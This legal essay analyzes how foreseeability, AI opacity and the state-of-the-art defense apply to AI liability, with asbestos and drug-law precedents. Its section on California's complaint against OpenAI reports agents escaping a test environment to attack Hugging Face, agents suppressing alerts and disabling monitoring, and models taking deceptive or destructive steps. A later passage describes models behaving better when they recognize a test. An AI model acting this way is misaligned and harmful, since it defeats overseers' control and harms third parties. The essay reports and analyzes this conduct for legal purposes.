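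Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, makes this argument mainly about deployers, the businesses and professionals who use an AI system. A hospital that relies on a program to read scans knows the program will sometimes miss a tumor. Herbosch compares relying on AI to other kinds of risk-taking, and he doesn't think the hospital is liable for every mistake. The law does not expect doctors to save every patient, and relying on AI may be reasonable if the burden of further precautions would outweigh their benefit. A plaintiff must therefore show more than that the deployer or developer could foresee the category of error.

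Herbosch assumes that current systems perform specific tasks and that their possible harms are therefore easy to list. He concedes that a future "strong AI" might behave in entirely unforeseeable ways, which could make even the category of harm unpredictable. General-purpose agents already fit his assumption poorly. They can write code, send messages and use other people's computers, so they can do many more kinds of damage than a program that reads scans, which can fail in only a few ways. The medication assistant is an easier case because the company sells it for one purpose, which carries an obvious danger of overdose.

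The reply also works only if the category is reasonably narrow. A category as broad as "harm caused by AI" would bring back the original objection. American law can narrow it through the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* volume on physical and emotional harm, which limits a defendant's liability to harms that result from the risks that made its conduct careless. The court therefore has to ask what the company should have done differently and which dangers that precaution was meant to prevent.

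The medication company should have tested for dangerous doses, and the patient suffered an overdose, so her injury is clearly within the risk that those tests are meant to reduce. Suppose another user asks how to thin a thick, alcohol-based medicine, and the assistant tells him to warm it on a gas stove, which starts a fire. Dose tests are not meant to prevent fires, so he would have to identify another precaution that the company should have taken.

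This approach answers the objection but makes the chief executive's statement less useful to the patient. The company can no longer claim that it had no idea anything could go wrong, but the patient still needs more specific evidence, such as complaints, test results or the purpose for which the company sold the assistant, to prove that the company should have foreseen overdoses.

### Abungu's proposal

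Abungu wants courts to relax the foreseeability requirement for injured people who sue AI developers, mainly at the duty stage. He proposes that courts keep existing law where it already favors plaintiffs, and use broad categories to decide duty where judges now look closely at the facts of each case. Juries would still examine the detailed facts when deciding breach and proximate cause.

Abungu's changes would depend on the state. He would leave the law alone in states such as Oregon, where courts effectively presume a duty. Judges in Iowa and Nebraska also start from a presumption but can set it aside for policy reasons. He would let them do so only in extraordinary situations, such as a threat to national security. He would change the law most in states like New York, where judges would have to treat as foreseeable any personal injury resulting from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction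 of a developer's autonomous agent.

Abungu gives the example of an agent that schedules operations at a hospital and wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer might argue that nobody could have anticipated the mistake because it came from an unusual interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. A judge who looked closely at the facts might accept this and dismiss the case. Under his rule, the family would get past the duty stage, and the developer could make the same argument to the jury.

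Abungu's main reason is that developers chose to build opaque and autonomous systems because those systems perform better. He thinks it would be unfair to let them use the resulting unpredictability as a defense. This is a good argument about who should pay for an accident, but it isn't evidence that anyone foresaw it, because a company can choose an opaque design and still be surprised by a particular danger.

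Abungu's category of misuse, misalignment or malfunction also covers nearly everything that could go wrong with an agent. He accepts this because he relies on the jury stages to limit liability. Under his proposal, the jury rather than the judge would decide what the developer could have predicted, and the developer's public admissions are likely to have more effect on a jury.

The proposal might change little in California, where many leading developers are headquartered, because the state's supreme court already describes duty in general terms. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), which involved a truck driver who had stopped beside a freeway for a snack, the court asked whether the category of conduct at issue was likely enough to cause the kind of harm that occurred. The proposal also covers only agents that carry out multistep tasks with little or no supervision. The medication assistant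 only answers questions, so its patients would not benefit unless courts extended the proposal.

### California's complaint against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an attack on Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that about 700 AI agents attacked the platform in July for roughly two and a half days. The agents ran on experimental models and should have stayed inside OpenAI's research environment. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

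They allege that the models "do not behave predictably" and that OpenAI knew this. As in the plaintiff's argument above, this unpredictability is part of their case for foreseeability. They do not allege that OpenAI could have predicted an attack on this particular company in this particular week. They also allege that OpenAI's models could find new weaknesses in computer networks and attack them without human help, and that OpenAI knew the models often took destructive or deceptive steps to finish a task. According to their allegations, OpenAI left out or removed safeguards during experiments, used a test environment that the models could break out of, and failed to supervise the models properly.

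These additions make the argument much stronger than unpredictability alone would, because they identify the kind of harm. If a company gives a model hacking skills, removes its safeguards and puts it in a poorly contained test environment, a cyberattack is the obvious danger. The state also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. If OpenAI saw those signs and ignored them, it had actual notice, but if it missed them, the state would have to argue that a reasonable company would have noticed.

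The state relies on several of OpenAI's own statements, which are not equally useful for proving what it could have foreseen in July:

- OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to the state's lawyers. These warnings are good evidence that it knew about the category of harm.
- It had assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. The state uses these assurances mainly to show deception, but they also suggest that OpenAI understood why containment mattered.
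- It told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to the state. Incidents before the attack would be strong evidence of notice, but later ones would not.
- In early October, it reported that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. About a month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, describes how the state uses both reports. They came after the attack, so they are better evidence of continuing danger than of what OpenAI knew in July.

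The gap between 80 and 27 could also weaken a defense based on what the whole field knew. Other companies could not have learned from incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed, so OpenAI may have been able to foresee more than its competitors.

OpenAI responded that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab had found (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It added that it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. This was a statement to the press, so OpenAI's lawyers may well argue something different in court.

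The remark about other labs would be a risky answer to the claim that the attack was foreseeable, because if every major lab had identified the problem, OpenAI presumably knew about it too. The remark might help more on breach, because OpenAI could argue that no lab had found a reliable solution and that its own precautions were normal for the industry. Courts treat industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, but they can still find a whole industry careless.

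The state claims OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights a community shares. It wants court orders to stop the practices, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The state is not suing for negligence or product liability. Product liability would have been a poor fit because OpenAI was testing the experimental models internally rather than selling them.

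Foreseeability therefore has a different role here than in an injured person's suit. To prove a fraudulent practice under the Unfair Competition Law, the state needs to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, not that anyone could have foreseen the attack. Knowledge of the danger may matter more to the nuisance claim. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. For now, "entirely foreseeable" is only an allegation, and even if California wins, a judge in a negligence case would have to decide separately whether a plaintiff's injury was foreseeable.

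### The Florida State University case

OpenAI has made a very different argument about foreseeability in a Florida lawsuit, in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known about the gunman's plans and that the law did not require it to give a warning that might have stopped him.

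This argument is about a person's unpredictability rather than the model's, so OpenAI could make it even if it understood every weight in ChatGPT. It relies on an old principle that people generally have no duty to protect others from a third party's crimes, unless they have a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, however, a crime does not excuse a careless defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the conduct careless. For example, a burglary does not excuse a hotel that left its guests' doors without locks.

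The plaintiff might also cite *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. But a chatbot company is not a therapist, and a Florida appeals court refused to adopt the rule in 1991.

Amodei's admission that nobody knows why a model chooses one word over another would not help the plaintiff much in this case. Evidence that the gunman had revealed his plans in his conversations, or that OpenAI knew its chatbot sometimes encouraged violent users, would help more.

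### What AB 316 bars

California's AB 316 took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the law, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue, as a defense, that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Air Canada made an argument of this kind in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after its website chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about discounted fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the customer. AB 316 would rule out a similar argument in California.

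The statute still allows a defendant to raise other defenses, including evidence that its AI did not cause the injury, that the injury was unforeseeable, or that someone else was partly to blame. The medication company could not defend itself by saying that its assistant chose the dose independently, but it could argue that no reasonable developer would have anticipated the mistake. The two arguments can sound very similar, especially when the company's evidence is that the model did something nobody programmed it to do. It is uncertain how judges will distinguish them.

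AB 316 therefore does not stop a developer from using opacity to argue that harm was unforeseeable. No developer is reported to have made that argument in the suits over Hugging Face, the Florida shooting, ChatGPT's psychological effects or the teenager's death in *Garcia*. OpenAI has instead relied on the gunman's crime and on its claim that ChatGPT is a service. Character Technologies argued in *Garcia* that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output.

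Developers have good reasons to prefer arguments that do not rely on opacity. A company that used opacity as a defense would have to persuade a jury that it did not understand its own product, and the plaintiff's lawyer could then ask why the company had sold it.

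## The state-of-the-art defense in American law

In a product liability case, the state-of-the-art defense is the argument that nobody could have known of the danger or made a safer design with the knowledge and technology available when the company sold the product. A developer's admission that the whole field does not understand its models seems well suited to this defense. Lawyers use "state of the art" in three senses, and how much the admission helps depends on which one the court adopts.

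### Custom, feasibility and knowability

The phrase can refer to industry custom, meaning what other companies usually do. It can refer to technical feasibility, meaning the safest design that someone could practically have built at the time. Or it can refer to knowability, meaning the dangers that science could have discovered by then. (European law has its own version of the knowability argument, the development risk defense.)

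The medication company would rely on custom by showing that its competitors also sold health chatbots without testing them for dangerous doses. It would rely on feasibility by arguing that no filter then available could catch dangerous doses without blocking safe ones, and on knowability by arguing that no test then available would have exposed the bad answer.

Industry custom is the weakest form of the defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios then, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a useful device. The *Restatement (Third)* applies a similar rule to product design in comment d to section 2. A jury can find a design defective because a safer one was practical, even if no manufacturer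 had adopted or considered it when the product went on sale.

Design claims therefore depend heavily on feasibility. Claims about a missing warning depend mostly on whether the danger was knowable. Feasibility is rarely in dispute in those cases, because a company that knows of a danger can nearly always describe it on a label. Under comment m, nobody can warn specifically of an unforeseeable danger, but a seller is held to know whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. The comment also requires the plaintiff, in both design and warning cases, to prove that manufacturers in the field knew or should have known of the danger.

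### What an expert would have known

American law on unknowable dangers grew largely out of asbestos lawsuits. Clarence Borel installed industrial insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 to 1969. He knew the asbestos dust was bad for him, but he and the other insulators thought it dissolved in the lungs. He developed asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and then mesothelioma, a cancer, and died before his case came to trial. During his career no manufacturer had warned insulators about the dust or tested its products' effects on them. The companies argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger until about 1968.

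A federal appeals court upheld a jury's verdict against asbestos manufacturers in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973). Doctors had been reporting asbestosis in textile workers since the 1920s, and one of the companies' experts conceded that the disease was common knowledge in the 1930s. Judge John Minor Wisdom held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert. They must keep up with research and test their own products as thoroughly as the danger warrants. A manufacturer may not "rely unquestioningly on others to sound the hue and cry". But Wisdom limited the duty to warn to dangers that are reasonably foreseeable or scientifically discoverable.

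The companies had relied on a 1945 survey of insulators in Navy shipyards, which found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But 95 percent of the men had done the job for less than ten years, and asbestosis usually takes ten to twenty years or more to appear, so the survey had little chance of finding it. An AI developer would have the same problem if it tested its chatbot only in short conversations and the chatbot went wrong after several hours.

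### New Jersey's change of mind

New Jersey's supreme court removed Wisdom's limit in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982). Pipefitters, power company employees and other workers had sued over asbestos exposure going back to the 1930s. The manufacturers replied that until the 1960s American doctors thought the danger was confined to textile mills, where workers breathed much more dust. The court assumed this was true without deciding the question, and held that a company could be strictly liable for failing to warn of a danger that nobody could have discovered.

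Justice Morris Pashman gave three reasons. First, the price of a product should include the cost of the injuries it causes, so that manufacturers and buyers share that cost instead of leaving it with the victims. Second, companies that have to pay for undiscovered dangers will spend more on looking for them, and the state of scientific knowledge at any time depends partly on that spending. Third, a trial about knowability would be confusing, because each side would call historians of science to speculate about what someone could have discovered in a given year, and what would have been discoverable if the industry had spent the right amount on safety.

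Pashman's point about research spending applies unusually well to AI. Ramakrishnan observes that society relies heavily on the leading developers to discover and understand the risks of their own models. When one of them says the field did not know about a danger, the field may not have known partly because that developer had not looked for it.

The court retreated two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman's father, a doctor, had given her the antibiotic Declomycin several times between 1960 and 1963, when she was a small child, and her permanent teeth came in gray. Lederle, which made the drug, argued that nobody had known of this side effect when it published its instructions to doctors. The court agreed with Lederle about the law. A manufacturer has to warn only of dangers that it knew about or should have known about from information it could reasonably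 obtain, because a warning of an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing". The judges did not overrule *Beshada*, which three of them had joined, but they limited it to its own circumstances. A 2020 New Jersey Courts summary of another asbestos case still repeats *Beshada*'s holding.

Lederle still lost the appeal. In November 1962 it had proposed to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a warning about tooth discoloration for the whole family of drugs that included Declomycin, then sold Declomycin without that warning for another year. The FDA had replied that there was practically no specific evidence against Declomycin, but eight doctors complained to the company about stained teeth in 1963. The court ordered a new trial and put the burden of proof on the manufacturer, because a manufacturer is the expert on its product and often does its own testing. Lederle would have to show that information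 about the risk was not reasonably available or obtainable. The judges also counted complaints from doctors and consumers as information, so a company may have to warn before scientists have proved that its product causes the harm.

### California and Massachusetts

California's leading case, *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991), matters most to AI developers because the grouped suits against OpenAI are in California courts. Carl Anderson, an electrician at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard from 1941 to 1976, alleged that he became ill from working near crews who were installing and removing asbestos insulation. The trial judge excluded evidence of what scientists knew at the time. The state's supreme court held that manufacturers accused of failing to warn may show that the danger was "neither known nor knowable" when they sold the product. The majority reasoned that otherwise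 manufacturers would be automatically liable for every injury from a product without a warning, which would make them their customers' insurers.

The California defense is still narrower than the defense to a negligence claim. The court measures knowability by the best generally recognized scientific knowledge of the time, not by what a reasonable manufacturer believed. A company whose own tests found no danger might reasonably decide not to warn and avoid liability for negligence, but it would be strictly liable if the scientific community already recognized the danger. If outside researchers had shown that the medication assistant's underlying model mishandled missed doses, and experts generally accepted the result, the company could not rely on its own clean tests.

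Justice Allen Broussard agreed with the majority but added that state-of-the-art evidence may be irrelevant if the plaintiff relies only on the consumer expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. He cited a 1985 case about a woman who developed toxic shock syndrome from using tampons, in which the appeals court approved the trial judge's refusal to tell jurors that the manufacturer had no duty to warn of unknowable dangers. The patient in the medication case could also rely only on this test, arguing that people do not expect a medication assistant to tell them to take a dangerous dose. The majority in *Anderson* did not decide whether state-of-the-art evidence is relevant under the test.

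Massachusetts had long presumed that manufacturers knew every danger in their products. Its highest court abandoned that presumption in *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp.* (1998), although the manufacturer in that case had known a great deal about its product's dangers. Florence Vassallo received silicone breast implants in 1977, and a surgeon removed them in 1993 after one had ruptured. The manufacturer, Heyer-Schulte, had received 129 complaints about ruptures in 1976 alone. It had done few animal studies and no clinical ones. When it began buying its gel from Dow Corning, it relied mainly on Dow Corning's animal tests, even though a Heyer-Schulte scientist had written that the data left many questions unanswered. The gel then failed Heyer-Schulte's ninety-day toxicity test, and nothing in the trial record indicated that the company ever repeated the test.

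The court upheld the verdict that Heyer-Schulte, whose liability Baxter had assumed, had been negligent. It then revised Massachusetts's strict rule on warnings, reasoning that the law should demand only what people are able to do. Under the revised rule, companies are no longer liable for failing to warn of dangers that were not reasonably foreseeable, or that reasonable testing before the sale could not have revealed. They must still know what an expert in the field would know and warn at least their buyers of dangers they discover after the sale.

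In Massachusetts, failing to test a product is not enough to make a company liable. Citing an earlier case against General Motors, the court noted that a missing test matters only if it would have produced useful information. This can be hard to prove, as *Vassallo* shows. No epidemiological study had firmly linked implants to the immune disease the plaintiff's experts described, and later scientific reviews did not find good evidence of a link. The evidence of rupture and scarring was much stronger.

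Monsanto later won a case under the revised rule, brought by a Massachusetts town over PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals, in building caulk. According to the law firm Nutter, the federal appeals court found that nobody could reasonably have foreseen in 1969 that PCBs would evaporate from caulk at levels that would require a cleanup. The judges considered that particular danger rather than the dangers of PCBs in general. A developer could cite the decision against a plaintiff whose only evidence is a general statement that AI models are unpredictable.

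### Montana's dissent

Montana's supreme court refused to follow the majority of states. Charles Sternhagen worked for a crop-spraying business in the summers of 1948 to 1950. He learned in 1981 that he had cancer, and after he died of it, his estate blamed the weedkiller 2,4-D. Dow and the other manufacturers disputed the link and argued that medical researchers in the 1940s had no reason to suspect the weedkiller. In *Sternhagen v. Dow Co.* (1997), the court held that evidence that a danger was undiscoverable at the time is inadmissible in strict liability cases, whether the claim concerns manufacturing, design or warnings. Montana courts were to treat a manufacturer as if it had known even of undiscoverable dangers.

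The court reasoned that strict liability depends on the condition of the product, not on what the manufacturer did or knew. It added that a company can insure itself and spread the cost of injuries among its customers, while an injured person may be ruined. The court said this was not absolute liability, because the plaintiff must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The companies in Montana could therefore still argue that 2,4-D does not cause cancer, but they could not argue that they had no way of knowing that it did.

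Montana's legislature has since weakened this position. Doerler (2023) explains in *Montana Significantly Revises Its Product Liability Laws* that a seller can now defend itself by showing that no reasonable alternative available at the time of the first sale would have made the product safer. This defense concerns feasibility, so it may leave the court's rule on undiscoverable dangers intact. A plaintiff could also argue that a printed warning is a reasonable alternative that has always been available.

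### What opacity proves about knowability

Courts have yet to apply these cases to a language model's opacity. Outside Montana, a developer would probably argue that nobody in the field understands how models produce their answers, so nobody could have known that its model would tell a particular patient to double her dose. The developer would normally need an expert witness to support this argument, because its executives' essays are hearsay when the company offers them.

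The argument succeeds only if discovering a model's bad answers requires understanding how the model works. The asbestos companies could have counted sick insulators without knowing how a fiber scars a lung, and courts have long dealt with drugs whose mechanism nobody knew. The medication company could likewise have paid pharmacists to check its assistant's answers about doses.

The rarer the fault, the less likely that testing would have found it. With 50,000 relevant questions, the company would have about a 99 percent chance of seeing a fault that appears once in 10,000 answers, but only about a 0.5 percent chance of seeing one that appears once in 10 million. A court could easily find that the more common fault was discoverable. The company would have a respectable defense for the rarer one, unless a better method than random questioning was available, such as concentrating on drugs where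 a double dose can kill.

In an AI case, the two sides may be able to settle part of this dispute by experiment. If the developer has kept the version of the model that hurt the patient, an expert can run the tests the company skipped and count the failures. The result could supply the proof that Massachusetts requires and would replace some of the speculation that Pashman feared. But an expert who has read the patient's conversation already knows what to ask. The jury would find it harder to decide whether a careful tester would have thought of those questions before the release.

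The medication company may also have licensed its model from a larger developer and relied on that developer's safety tests. The older cases weigh against this arrangement. Wisdom did not let asbestos manufacturers leave it to others to warn of the danger, and Heyer-Schulte's reliance on Dow Corning's data was part of the evidence against it. A general safety test of a chatbot may contain very few questions about missed doses, so the company that sells the medical product has good reason to run its own tests.

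A developer's best argument that a fault was unknowable is evaluation awareness, because a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test could pass even a large and sensible set of questions. However, a developer that has written about this problem, as Anthropic has, knows that a clean result is weaker evidence than it looks. Its defense would be stronger if it could show that it also searched for the fault in other ways, such as by monitoring real conversations, and found nothing.

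The burden of proof may decide close cases. The *Restatement (Third)* requires the plaintiff to prove that the danger was discoverable, which is harder when there is general ignorance in the field. In New Jersey, *Feldman* requires the manufacturer to prove that it could not reasonably have obtained information about the danger. A chief executive's statement that nobody understands these models would do little to meet that burden without records of the company's tests and their results.

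### What developers can find out now

Developers can now examine a model's internals as well as ask it questions. In the planted-fault experiment that Amodei described in 2025, some of the teams that found the fault used interpretability tools. A plaintiff's expert could cite this as evidence that the tools can find a problem before anyone fully understands the model, and argue that a company selling medical advice should at least have tried them.

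The developer's expert would reply that finding a planted fault does not prove the tools can find one nobody suspects. Amodei's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, which implies it could not do so in 2025. In September 2026, Hubinger still thought auditing models would need new techniques. The plaintiff would have to show that the tools available at the time of the sale would probably have caught the fault that hurt her, which would be difficult on this evidence. She would usually do better to argue the company should have run ordinary dose tests.

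### How better tools raise the standard

Courts generally judge knowability as of the date the company sold or distributed the product, so a defense that works for one version of a model can fail for the next. In *Feldman*, the trial judge wrongly considered only what Lederle knew in 1960, when the child first took the drug. The supreme court pointed out that she was still taking it in 1963, after the company had learned of the danger.

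Suppose the medication company releases its assistant in March 2026, and in December researchers publish a cheap and reliable tool that detects dangerous dosing advice. A patient injured in June 2026 cannot blame the company for failing to use a tool that did not exist, although she can still argue that ordinary testing would have been enough. If the company releases a second version in February 2027 without using the tool, it will find it very hard to argue that a fault in that version was unknowable.

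The case is harder for a patient injured in February 2027 by the original version. After selling an ordinary product, a company usually has at most a duty to warn about dangers it discovers later. But a chatbot company keeps running its product after release, so the patient's lawyer would argue that each day's use is a new distribution, to be judged by the knowledge available that day. A court that rejected this argument might still require a warning, as the Massachusetts and New Jersey courts did for dangers discovered after a sale. A chatbot company can show every user a warning within hours.

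Companies do not all get the tools at the same time. If Anthropic kept a method to itself, a competitor in California could argue that the method was not part of the field's generally recognized knowledge, but Anthropic could not use that argument for a danger the method had already found.

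## Drugs sold with an unknown mechanism

Drug companies have long sold medicines without being able to explain how they work, and US regulations require them to disclose this on the label. An AI developer would like courts to be no more alarmed by its admissions that it cannot explain its model than they are by these labels.

### What drug labels admit

The FDA (2017) requires a prescription drug's label to summarize how the drug works in the body (21 CFR 201.57). If the mechanism is unknown, the label must include a statement about the lack of information. A company can win approval without knowing the mechanism if it shows that the drug is safe and has some effect. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* gives the example of metformin, a common diabetes drug whose mechanism is still partly unclear.

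Pfizer's *Prescribing Information* for levetiracetam, a widely used epilepsy drug, describes the precise mechanism of the drug's effect on seizures as unknown. Researchers know that it binds to a protein called SV2A in brain cells, and that related compounds which bind more tightly protect mice better against seizures, but they don't understand what the binding does. Interpretability research often produces the same kind of partial knowledge, in which researchers find a pattern inside a model that accompanies some behavior but can't give the full explanation.

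The label for lithium, a drug prescribed for mania, also lists its specific biochemical mechanism as unknown. DrugCentral, an online drug database, reproduces that passage along with a prominent warning that lithium can be toxic at doses close to the effective ones. Doctors should therefore have prompt and accurate blood tests available before they start treatment. By measuring the lithium in a patient's blood, they can keep the patient safe even though nobody can fully explain how the drug acts on the brain.

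Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, classified the mechanism as unclear for 49 of the 583 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2013 to 2023 (about 8 percent), compared with 12 of 424 for the European Medicines Agency (about 3 percent). They think the FDA may be more willing to accept treatments that scientists do not fully understand, although the two agencies did not review all the same drugs. Neither count includes older medicines such as lithium.

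### Why the statement does not make a company liable

A statement that a drug's mechanism is unknown does not identify any danger. Scientists understand well how the blood thinner warfarin works, and it can still cause fatal bleeding. A patient who sues over a drug still has to prove a defect or carelessness, and ignorance of the mechanism proves neither by itself.

The company can also offer evidence of the drug's effects from controlled trials, in which researchers randomly assign patients to take the drug or a placebo and then compare the results. According to the FDA label for Keppra, a brand of levetiracetam, 13 percent of adults taking it in trials had behavioral symptoms such as aggression or anxiety, compared with 6 percent of those taking a placebo. The difference is good evidence that the drug causes some of these symptoms, even though its mechanism is unknown.

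Researchers can find a danger common to drugs that work in different ways. The Keppra label describes a combined analysis of 199 trials of 11 epilepsy drugs, in which 0.43 percent of patients taking a drug had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 0.24 percent of those taking a placebo, or roughly one extra case for every 530 patients. Because the risk appeared with drugs that have different mechanisms, the label extends the warning to all epilepsy drugs. The label also notes that most of the trials lasted no more than 24 weeks, so researchers could not assess the risk after that. This is more useful to a doctor than a general statement that the drug is poorly understood, because it helps her know when to be careful.

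The FDA must approve the drug before the company can sell it, normally based on at least two well-controlled studies. The agency also approves the label after a "thorough analysis" of the company's application, according to the FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006). A doctor then decides whether the drug suits a particular patient. Under the learned intermediary rule, which most states follow, a company generally satisfies its duty to warn by giving adequate warnings to the doctor rather than to the patient.

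None of this protects a company that has evidence of a danger and leaves it off the label, as Lederle did in *Feldman*, the case about gray teeth.

### When nobody had studied the effects

Thalidomide shows what can happen when a company has not studied a drug's relevant effects either. The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957 and promoted it as exceptionally safe. Doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, although the company had not established that it was safe for a fetus. By the time Grünenthal withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961, the drug had caused severe birth defects, most visibly missing or shortened limbs, in roughly 10,000 children worldwide.

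Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. In 1962 Congress strengthened the agency's powers and required companies to prove that new drugs work.

Careful testing might not have exposed the danger. Rats and mice are largely resistant to the effect, but rabbits are not, so a company could have tested pregnant animals and still missed it by choosing the wrong species.

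The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy. Scientists did not yet know how it harmed a fetus, and did not identify the main protein involved until 2010. But they knew which patients were in danger and when, so the FDA could require pregnancy tests, contraception and tight control over who received the drug.

### Comment k and *Brown*

Some of drug companies' protection comes from special rules for drugs. In 1965, section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* set out strict liability for defective products, but comment k to that section made an exception for useful products that are "incapable of being made safe" with present knowledge. Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which could have very serious side effects but prevented a dreadful death. Such a product is not defective if the company prepares it properly and gives proper warnings.

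Comment k also covers new or experimental drugs that nobody can yet call safe, if "such experience as there is justifies the marketing and use of the drug". This passage would be highly favorable to an AI developer because it protects a seller that is openly uncertain about its product. But the developer would still need a record of use good enough to justify the sale and would have to warn of the risks it had recognized.

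Critics complain that comment k does not make clear which drugs qualify for its exception. Most states that have considered the question decide it drug by drug. In *Toner v. Lederle Laboratories* (1987), a case about a childhood vaccine, Idaho's supreme court limited the exception to products whose benefits outweighed their risks and for which no safer feasible alternative existed at the time. A company may therefore need a full trial to find out whether comment k protects it.

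California's supreme court adopted a simpler rule in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), holding that no prescription drug company is strictly liable for a defective design, so patients must prove negligence instead. The court also limited liability for failure to warn to dangers that were known or scientifically knowable, the rule that *Anderson* later applied to asbestos. The plaintiffs alleged that DES, a synthetic hormone prescribed to their mothers to prevent miscarriages, had injured them before birth. Researchers had linked DES in 1971 to a rare vaginal cancer in the daughters of women who took it.

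The court feared that strict liability would keep valuable drugs off the market or make them too expensive. One of its examples was the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, whose price had risen from 11 cents a dose in 1982 to $11.40 in 1986, mostly to cover possible lawsuits.

*Brown* spares companies the uncertainty of a separate inquiry for each drug, but it gives a cosmetic treatment the same protection as a cancer drug. DES itself was a poor example of a risk worth taking, because a controlled trial at the University of Chicago had found in 1953 that it did not prevent miscarriages. Doctors went on prescribing it for years.

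The *Restatement (Third)* uses a different test in section 6(c). A prescription drug has a defective design only if reasonable doctors who knew its foreseeable risks and benefits would not prescribe it to any class of patients. Thalidomide's design is not defective under this test, because doctors have good reason to prescribe it to some people with leprosy. A pregnant woman who received it could still sue over a missing warning, but not over the design.

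Supporters of the test argue that a drug that is right for some patients should stay on the market, and that good warnings can keep it from the others. Nebraska's supreme court rejected the test in *Freeman v. Hoffman-La Roche* (2000), a case about the acne drug Accutane. The court found little support for it in earlier decisions and objected that a company could escape liability for a design by finding any group of patients who would benefit. A general-purpose chatbot would easily pass a similar test because it is useful to programmers, even if it is dangerous to patients who ask it about doses.

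Courts have yet to apply comment k, *Brown* or section 6(c) to a language model. A California appeals court extended *Brown* to implanted medical devices in 1992, but those devices, like prescription drugs, reach patients through a doctor. Unless California's courts extend *Brown* much further, an AI developer whose model counts as a product will face ordinary strict liability for its design.

### The limits of approval

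Drug companies have also argued that FDA approval should block lawsuits over their labels. The US Supreme Court rejected the broad version of this argument in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, went to a clinic with a migraine and received Wyeth's nausea drug Phenergan by IV push, an injection directly into a vein. Some of the drug entered an artery, and she developed gangrene and lost her forearm. The FDA-approved label warned of this risk but did not tell doctors to avoid IV push.

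A jury awarded Levine about $7 million. Wyeth argued that it could not obey both the FDA, which had approved the label, and a state jury that wanted a stronger one. The Court disagreed because federal rules allowed a company to strengthen a warning on its own while the FDA reviewed the change. Wyeth could have won with clear evidence that the agency would have rejected the stronger warning. Justice Stevens noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and companies had better access to information about their products than the agency did, especially after release.

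Congress can give federal approval more weight as a defense. The federal pesticide law, unlike the law on prescription drugs, expressly forbids states from adding their own labeling requirements. According to Law360's *High Court Sends Back $28M Roundup Verdict After Durnell*, the Supreme Court recently held that federal law barred failure-to-warn claims over the weedkiller Roundup. AI developers currently have no federal approval of their models to cite in either way.

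### Gilead and the safer drug

A company may also learn of a safer alternative while it is still selling the original product. The California Supreme Court considered what the company then owes its customers in a case about two HIV drugs from Gilead Sciences. The plaintiffs alleged that TDF, which the FDA first approved in 2001, had injured their kidneys, bones or teeth. They conceded that TDF was not defective but claimed that Gilead had unreasonably delayed TAF, a related drug they considered equally effective and less toxic.

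Gilead had compared the drugs in a 14-day trial with 30 patients, 20 of whom took TAF. It stopped developing TAF in 2004, resumed in 2010 and won approval in 2015, two years before its patent on TDF was due to expire. The plaintiffs alleged that Gilead had timed TAF's development to maximize its profits from both drugs. Gilead denied this and argued that the early results had not shown TAF to be safer. A state appeals court allowed the negligence claim to go ahead in January 2024.

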